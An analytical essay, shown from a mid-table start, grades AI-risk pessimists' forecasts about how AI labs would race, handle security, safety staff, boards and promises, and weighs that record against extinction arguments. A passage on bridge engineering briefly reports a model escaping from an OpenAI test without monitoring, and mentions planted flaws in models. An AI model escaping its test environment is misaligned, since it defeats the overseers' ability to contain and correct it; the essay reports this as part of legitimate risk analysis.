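|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

However, adding teams lowers the risk if each team knows only its own capability and if skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

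Shah argued that developers would be careful because a catastrophe would hurt them too. In the model, a catastrophe also hurts every team, yet the teams still take risks, so his argument holds only if enmity is also low. With *e* at 0.1, the chance of disaster for five fully informed teams falls from 67 per cent to about 12 per cent. OpenAI's founders wanted somebody other than Google to get there first, and Anthropic's founders think it better that careful developers lead, so enmity in this sense is clearly above zero.

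Epoch's index shows everybody which lab is ahead, and the lead is usually a matter of weeks, which is close to the model's dangerous case. Yet the labs take more precautions than the model implies a leader would with almost no lead. The model leaves out customers, courts and governments, all of which can punish a careless company before a final disaster. Commenters on *AI arms race* suggested adding a regulator to the model, and noted that an AI might need to be fairly safe to work at all.

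The model is not fully independent of the pessimists, either. MIRI records that Carl Shulman contributed to it while he was a research fellow there.

### What the commercial baseline would have predicted in 2017

Competition and investor pressure give reason to expect hurried launches, secrecy, weak safety teams and chief executives who outlast their boards. The history of self-regulation also shows that companies write voluntary codes when they fear regulation, and that these codes change less than the companies promise. American chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care after the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands of people. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were improving their environmental record more slowly than other firms.

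This baseline has an unfair advantage because someone who already knows what happened can choose which commercial tendencies to include. The 2013 model covers only the race. In 2017 a commercial observer might just as easily have predicted that Google would use its money and staff to keep a small nonprofit from catching up. The baseline also wasn't obvious to well-informed people at the time. Open Philanthropy judged OpenAI largely by its leaders' values, and paid for a seat on its board, which later lost a power struggle with the chief executive.

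| Claim | Pessimists | Less pessimistic forecasters | Commercial baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and openness | A race, fed by open publication | Shah: competition does limited harm | A race, with growing secrecy |
| Security | Secrets will leak | Karnofsky: weak now, but a few good people could help a lot | No better than at other technology firms |
| Safety staff | Too little power | Shah: developers will fix faults as they appear | Too little power when money or chips are short |
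| Boards | Cannot be relied on | Open Philanthropy: a good director can help | Successful chief executives usually win |
| New labs | Inadequate by default | Karnofsky: a careful lab is possible but hard to identify | Much like the old ones |
| Promises | Will not hold | Karnofsky: even loose standards help | Written under threat, loosened later |
| Warnings | Society will not wake up | Christiano: perhaps no useful response; Shah: repairs after failures | Stop, repair, resume |

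The pessimists' predictions match the baseline on most of these claims because the motives described in their own texts are ordinary. Mr. Topaz's fear of competitors and the researchers' wish for status and pay would work the same way in a company that had nothing to do with AGI.

The two views differ on publication, the size of the organisation that would build AGI, and whether a lab's directors or its chief executive needed more watching. The baseline was more accurate on publication and so far seems more accurate on the organisation's size.

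The pessimists gain most against the people who expected character or self-interest to restrain the labs. Suppose that Shah in 2019 would have given a 40 per cent chance that a leading lab would drop a safety promise and blame its competitors, and that a pessimist would have given 80. The ratio is then 2 in the pessimist's favour. A commercial observer might have said 80 as well, so the same event gives the pessimist nothing over the baseline. (These percentages are guesses.)

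Shah and the baseline, however, predicted repairs after accidents better than the pessimists did. Both expected developers to fix a system that had visibly failed, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so. The pessimists had given readers little reason to expect this.

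## What the cases have in common, where they differ and how much they show

Three of the seven claims about the labs contain two forecasts that came out differently, so there are ten verdicts to compare.

| Claim | Public from | Kind | Verdict | Did rivals expect the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs will race, and none will get a safe lead | May 2022 | Default behaviour | Borne out so far | Yes, the commercial baseline |
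| Open publication will feed the race | Late 2021 | Default behaviour | Partly borne out | No, the baseline implied growing secrecy |
| No lab will be secure against a major government | December 2017 in outline, May 2022 in detail | Anti-prediction | Borne out | Yes, the baseline |
| Safety staff will have too little power | November 2017 | Default behaviour, told about drones | Partly borne out | Yes, the baseline |
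| Safety work will be absent or fake | November 2017 | Default behaviour, told about drones | Not borne out in the ordinary sense | No, Shah expected real repairs |
| Boards will fail to control their labs | December 2017 in outline | Requirement, with a forecast implied | Partly borne out | Yes, and the baseline picked the winner better |
| New labs will lack the alignment mindset | May 2022 | Default behaviour | Borne out for three labs, not scorable for Safe Superintelligence | Yes for xAI and Meta, less so for Anthropic |
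| Labs will drop their promises under pressure | No dated statement | Inferred from older texts | Partly borne out | The baseline yes, supporters of the policies no |
| No event will convince everybody that AGI is near | October 2017 | Anti-prediction | Borne out so far | Yes, Christiano |
| Warnings will not make labs stop | No dated statement | Inferred from older texts | Partly borne out | No, Shah and the baseline expected repairs |

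Four of the ten predictions came true, five came partly true and one failed. Three of the four that came true were forecasts that something very demanding would not happen. They were that no lab would keep out a major government, that no new lab would start with a mindset hardly anyone has, and that no event would convince everybody. The fourth, that the labs would race, was the obvious guess for anyone who thought about competition.

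The verdicts are mixed on claims about choices a lab could easily have made differently, such as how to treat its safety staff or what to do after an accident. Those claims are a better test of a forecaster.

### Right direction, wrong details

The pessimists expected AI labs to put competition ahead of caution in most cases where the two conflicted. On the whole the labs have done so, but the pessimists were less accurate about how it would happen.

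Yudkowsky thought the leading labs would spread dangerous ideas by publishing them, but those labs became secretive, and other companies gave away model weights. He also worried about a careless board overruling careful technicians. At OpenAI, the board was trying to restrain the chief executive, and the staff helped defeat it. In both cases, anyone who had designed safeguards from his texts would have focused on the wrong people.

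Timing is harder to judge because the texts contain few dates. In late 2021 Yudkowsky expected rivals to follow the first AGI within a year or two. Today's leading models stay ahead for only weeks, so he may have been too optimistic about how long a leader's advantage would last. He also expected the heads of major research groups to dismiss the danger until AGI was almost complete, and several stopped doing so in 2026. His timing was off only slightly if AGI arrives in 2027, but by almost two decades if it arrives in 2045.

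The pessimists mostly overestimated how badly the more careful labs would behave. Google DeepMind's safety team grew, Anthropic and OpenAI paid for safeguards before they had proof of danger, and both stopped work they wanted to do. Yudkowsky said in 2025 that the differences between labs did not matter. That may be true for extinction, but the differences help a good deal in predicting how labs behave. Someone who knew only that every lab was inadequate could not have guessed that OpenAI's unhappy safety researchers would move to Anthropic, or that reviewers would find no meaningful safety team at xAI.

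The evidence also varies in quality. Anyone can compare two versions of a scaling policy, and former directors described the fight over OpenAI's board under oath. The evidence on security is much weaker, so that verdict is the most likely to change if somebody publishes new documents.

### What one event is worth

Take the forecast that a lab will dissolve its flagship safety team within three years, as OpenAI did with Superalignment. Suppose that the pessimists' view gave this a probability of 0.9, the commercial baseline 0.6, and an optimistic view, on which labs mean what they say about safety, 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody published such a forecast. The likelihood ratios are then:

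- against the baseline, 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5
- against the optimist, 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5

The end of the team is fairly strong evidence for the pessimists' view over the optimist's, but only weak evidence for it over the cynic's, which is the baseline. A reader who had thought the pessimists and the optimist equally likely to be right should now favour the pessimists by 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. A reader who had been evenly split between the pessimists' view and the baseline should favour the pessimists by 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent.

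Even a ratio of 1.5 is probably too high. Someone who had watched Microsoft and Meta break up their ethics teams might have estimated 0.85, which would make the ratio about 1.06.

Doing this for all seven claims and multiplying the results would be a mistake, because the same competition contributed to most of the cases. Multiplying is valid only if learning one outcome would not change what someone who already holds one of these views expects of the next. Seven ratios of 1.5 would multiply to 17, and seven of 4.5 to about 37,000, which would be enough to convince any optimist.

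A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose that seven bad events all depend on one hidden fact, whether competition among the labs is intense or mild. Each event has a 95 per cent chance of happening if competition is intense and a 10 per cent chance if it is mild. The three forecasts share those figures and differ only in the probability of intense competition, which is 94 per cent for the pessimist, 59 per cent for the baseline and 12 per cent for the optimist. For any single event, this gives the same 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 as before, but the ratios for all seven together are very different.

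| The pessimist compared with | One event | Seven events, multiplied as if independent | Seven events with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commercial baseline | 1.5 | 17 | 1.6 |
| The optimist | 4.5 | about 37,000 | 8 |

The first few events make it almost certain that competition is intense, and the rest add hardly anything. Because the two views disagreed only about competition, more events of this kind can't raise the ratio against the baseline above 1.6.

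Real cases are not this closely linked, so the right figure for seven bad events would be between the last two columns, probably much nearer the last one. The cases on safety staff and on boards even share their main evidence, since both come largely from one company within the same ten months, and Sutskever is central to both. The labs also did not behave badly in all seven cases, and each case where they did better than the pessimists expected lowers the total.

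### A standard that every lab fails

Critics can object that Yudkowsky's standard was so high that no lab could have met it. The objection largely holds against the claim that no project is adequate on all six dimensions, although MIRI itself thought a project could qualify.

The lower grades are a fairer test of whether Yudkowsky understands labs, because movement between them could have gone either way. He has little reason to care about them himself. As Bensinger reads him, a project has a real chance if it is adequate on all six dimensions and a tiny one if it falls short on any, so "token" and "improving" both mean that everybody dies. But a lab could have done several things that would have counted against the pessimists without being adequate.

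| What would have counted against the pessimists | Did it happen? |
|---|---|
| The leading labs stop publishing their main results | Largely, yes |
| A new lab reaches "improving" on most dimensions within five years | Yes, Anthropic |
| A lab delays frontier training without an accident to force it | Yes, by Anthropic's own account |
| A flagship safety team gets the computing power that its lab promised | No |
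| A board with mostly independent directors removes a chief executive and the decision lasts | No |
| A lab keeps a promise to pause, whatever its rivals do | No, Anthropic withdrew its promise first |

Three of the six happened, so the labs' conduct was not certain to confirm the pessimists' view. But the pessimists never published such a list, and writing one is easy once the results are known, which weakens this reply. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) handles this better. It grades eight predictions from an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published after leaving OpenAI, and states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

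The scorecard also provides some indirect support for the pessimists. The clearest miss it records is Aschenbrenner's expectation that open-source models would fade. He was wrong despite having worked inside a leading lab, so Yudkowsky's worry that capable systems would spread was a harder prediction than it now looks.

Yudkowsky had also used a much lower standard before he wrote *Six Dimensions*. In a March 2016 guest post for Econlib, he compared AGI projects with bridge building. He said nobody aiming at AGI put as much technical effort into finding what might go wrong as engineers put into double-checking an ordinary bridge. He heard some talk about keeping the bridge in the right hands, but none about how strong the steel had to be.

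Bridge engineers routinely meet that standard, so it is achievable. The comparison with the leading labs was fair in 2016 but is only partly fair now. The labs pay outsiders to attack their models, and Anthropic has tested whether investigators can find a flaw planted in one. But an engineer can look up the strength of steel, and nobody has an equivalent figure for a neural network. OpenAI also admitted in 2026 that it had not monitored the model that escaped from its test, although bridge engineers would normally take that kind of precaution.

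In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the case for doom more broadly. They examined Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they considered the closest thing to a standard version of that case, and concluded that it lacked the evidence to support its title. The three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, and their critics tell them that this will destroy the world. Barnett had complained earlier that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe. If the case for doom is consistent with anything that could happen before then, no observation made before then can refute it.

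One reply is that a theory can be tested only against another theory. If pessimists and optimists expect the same world until AGI arrives, earlier events cannot refute either view, so the optimists' is just as untestable. That logic is right, but Yudkowsky, unlike the optimists, wants governments to shut down a whole field, and people may reasonably want to see a risky prediction come true before they agree to that.

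The charge that the pessimists' claims are unfalsifiable is mostly wrong about their expectations for the labs, since several of those failed. It is more accurate about the forecast of extinction, because Yudkowsky could be wrong about everything labs do before then and still hold that whoever builds a superintelligence will kill everyone.

### Choosing the memorable hits

People who score old forecasts tend to remember the striking ones, and which forecasts they pick can decide the result. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, openly selected six examples to argue that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

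The two clearest of Garfinkel's examples are old. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI beyond human level in about 2008 or 2010. The third example is a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and writing an AI that rewrites itself, without much computing power. The other three concern how rigorously Yudkowsky argued and whether he has acknowledged his mistakes.

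Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. A reader of the link-post of *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* asked why he hadn't done one. Garfinkel later explained that he had used the first examples that came to mind and hadn't wanted to spend time on a thorough accounting. His post is good evidence that Yudkowsky has made some large, confident mistakes, but it can't show how often. None of the six examples is about how a lab would treat its staff, secrets or promises.

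Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has debated Yudkowsky at length, objected that counting mistakes rewards people who never say anything bold. For someone who opens up a new subject, he argued, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He would use Yudkowsky's record to decide which ideas deserve attention, but give less weight to his probability estimates. He also pointed out that anyone estimating several things at once has to ask whether the errors are correlated, which requires looking at the reasons behind the estimates.

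Rohin Shah answered that the probabilities can matter enormously. He had heard at second hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at about 99.99 per cent. At that figure, work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000. At anything under 50 per cent, AI risk reduces the value of such work by less than half. (Others in the discussion guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95 per cent.)

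The record on labs supports Ngo's way of using Yudkowsky's work more than it supports trusting Yudkowsky's numbers. In 2017 Yudkowsky asked who could erase a model, who could steal it and whether the safety staff had any power. Governments and labs now spend a lot of effort on those questions, though his answers to them were less reliable.

Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, tried a different method in August 2026. The attack on Hugging Face the month before had reminded him of what people worried about AI had been predicting since the 2000s, and he wanted to know how prescient they had been. He had Anthropic's Claude models assess four documents from before 2015:

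- Yudkowsky's paper on AI as a global risk, drafted in 2006
- Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008)
- Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, drafted in 2013
- a 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei

Muehlhauser summed up the assessments of Yudkowsky's paper and Bostrom's book in the same words, saying that each was mostly right about the shape of the problem and mostly wrong about the shape of the technology. The main finding on the 2013 conversation was that Yudkowsky had been both the most wrong and the most prescient participant.

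Muehlhauser asked the models for failures as well as successes and told them to look for errors in their own findings, but he said that he had not vetted their assessments. The models also had information about later events, so they may have read those events into vague passages. He chose documents that were already well known, and a striking success prompted the exercise. There is also a small conflict of interest, since Anthropic makes the models and its chief executive took part in one of the conversations they graded.

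Neither exercise tests the claims about labs, which are open to the same suspicion. One check is to add Yudkowsky's smaller, seldom-quoted forecasts. He was wrong about the Hollywood film, and his expectations that a small group would build AGI and that DeepMind would build it first now look doubtful. Adding these makes his record on the AI industry somewhat worse, so the choice of seven claims does not seem to have biased the comparison against him.

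The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, has a prediction record without this problem. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The success rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if partial successes count as half.

Counted in the same way, the pessimists' four successes and five partial successes out of ten come to 65 per cent. This does not show that they are better forecasters than the investors, because their claims have no deadlines, two of the claims are other people's inferences, and splitting or merging a few rows would change the score. The percentage also ignores how hard each prediction was. For example, someone who predicted every year that no lab would be adequate would probably be right every time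 for many years.

### From careless labs to extinction

Even if the pessimists had been right about everything the labs did, that might tell us little about whether AI will kill everyone. Bensinger (2023), a member of MIRI's staff, comes close to saying so in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*. He argues that the case for ruin needs strong claims about AI but only weak ones about society. The strong claims are that alignment is extremely hard and that there is no ordinary way to stop dangerous AGI from spreading. One of the weak claims is that if fifty large AI companies could use a dangerous AGI, at least one would.

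That assumption is indeed weak. If each company independently had only a 5 per cent chance of using the system, the chance that at least one of the fifty would use it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The result would be the same even if forty-seven or forty-eight of them behaved perfectly. But with only five companies, the chance falls to 23 per cent. So the short leads and the spread of open weights may be the most relevant part of the labs' record, more than how decent any one lab is, because they determine how many groups have access.

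Bensinger was answering two critics. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, thought MIRI's argument was "almost more about sociology than computer science/security", because it assumes that people react too late and fail to coordinate. He said the argument strikes people as overconfident because sociology is hard to predict. Stefan Schubert noted that nine of Bensinger's ten published reasons for expecting ruin were about AI systems and only one was about society. If the outcome depends on how society responds, which nobody knows, nobody should be nearly certain of doom.

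Bensinger accepted much of this. He called uncertainty about society one of the largest reasons he still had any hope. But he thought society would have to do something so far outside its usual behaviour that he could bet against it without knowing the details. He thought a public panic that led to bans on a lot of AI might delay superintelligence by five years, or with great luck twenty, but he would still expect a catastrophe if it came in 2055 instead of 2035.

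To show that Yudkowsky thinks the same way, Bensinger quoted an exchange in which Ngo asked Yudkowsky how governments would respond to AI and Yudkowsky answered, "Why would I be expected to know that?" Yudkowsky said he could offer only weak defaults and an endless list of possibilities, and he felt that Ngo was attributing a weaker position to him than he held. Ngo then guessed that Yudkowsky at least ruled out deep cooperation between the United States and China before AI had caused any disaster. Yudkowsky agreed, because he was sceptical of "political things that go better than any political thing has ever gone before".

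Yudkowsky has sometimes gone a little further. In September 2021, commenting on Ngo's list of possible levels of national effort, he wrote that an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to buy significant time, and that the world would end before any government came near it. The second claim is also an anti-prediction, and an easy one to make.

On this position, the pessimists' failed and correct predictions both count for less. If Yudkowsky never claimed to know how institutions would behave, OpenAI's halts in training and Anthropic's winter delay do not refute him. But if the social claims are so weak that nearly everybody accepts them, then nearly everybody expected labs to cut corners, and a lab that does so is no evidence for ruin in particular.

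Bad behaviour by labs can raise a reader's estimate of ruin only so far, because it isn't evidence about how hard alignment is. Suppose, for illustration, that she gives a 20 per cent chance that alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks, and believes that ruin requires both this and a careless response from society. Her estimate of ruin then can't exceed 20 per cent, however badly the labs behave. If she had put the chance of a careless response at 50 per cent and treated the two as independent, her estimate was 10 per cent, and it would rise to 20 if the labs' conduct completely convinced her that the response would be careless. If she had agreed with Bensinger from the start and put carelessness at 95 per cent, it would rise only from 19 to 20.

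The pessimists' technical and social claims partly overlap. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky attributed his grim outlook to technical difficulties and said that everybody would die even if the social situation were vastly better. His reason was that a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later. That is partly a claim about who else would build it and whether governments would let them, which is close to what Moskovitz meant.

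Bensinger also gave society a larger role in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions*. He imagined that researchers had learned to make an AGI do one narrow task safely, such as putting two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate. He called this the main obstacle, but thought that overcoming it would give humanity only "double-digit odds" of surviving and flourishing, which could mean 15 per cent or 80. Unless he meant the top of that range, the outcome would still depend heavily on who used the method and how carefully, so the conduct of labs would matter. He conceded in 2023 that two people who disagree about how readily Larry Page or Mark Zuckerberg would put the world at risk might also disagree about how long a good project would have to act, with one giving a median of eight months and the other twelve.

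The labs' record could also bear indirectly on extinction, as evidence of Yudkowsky's judgement, since someone who understood the labs early may deserve more trust on alignment. But predicting how managers behave under competition is a different skill from predicting how a trained network will behave when it is smarter than its makers. The exercises by Garfinkel and Muehlhauser, though flawed, both suggest that Yudkowsky's weakest forecasts were about the technology, and the case for ruin depends most on his claims about the technology.
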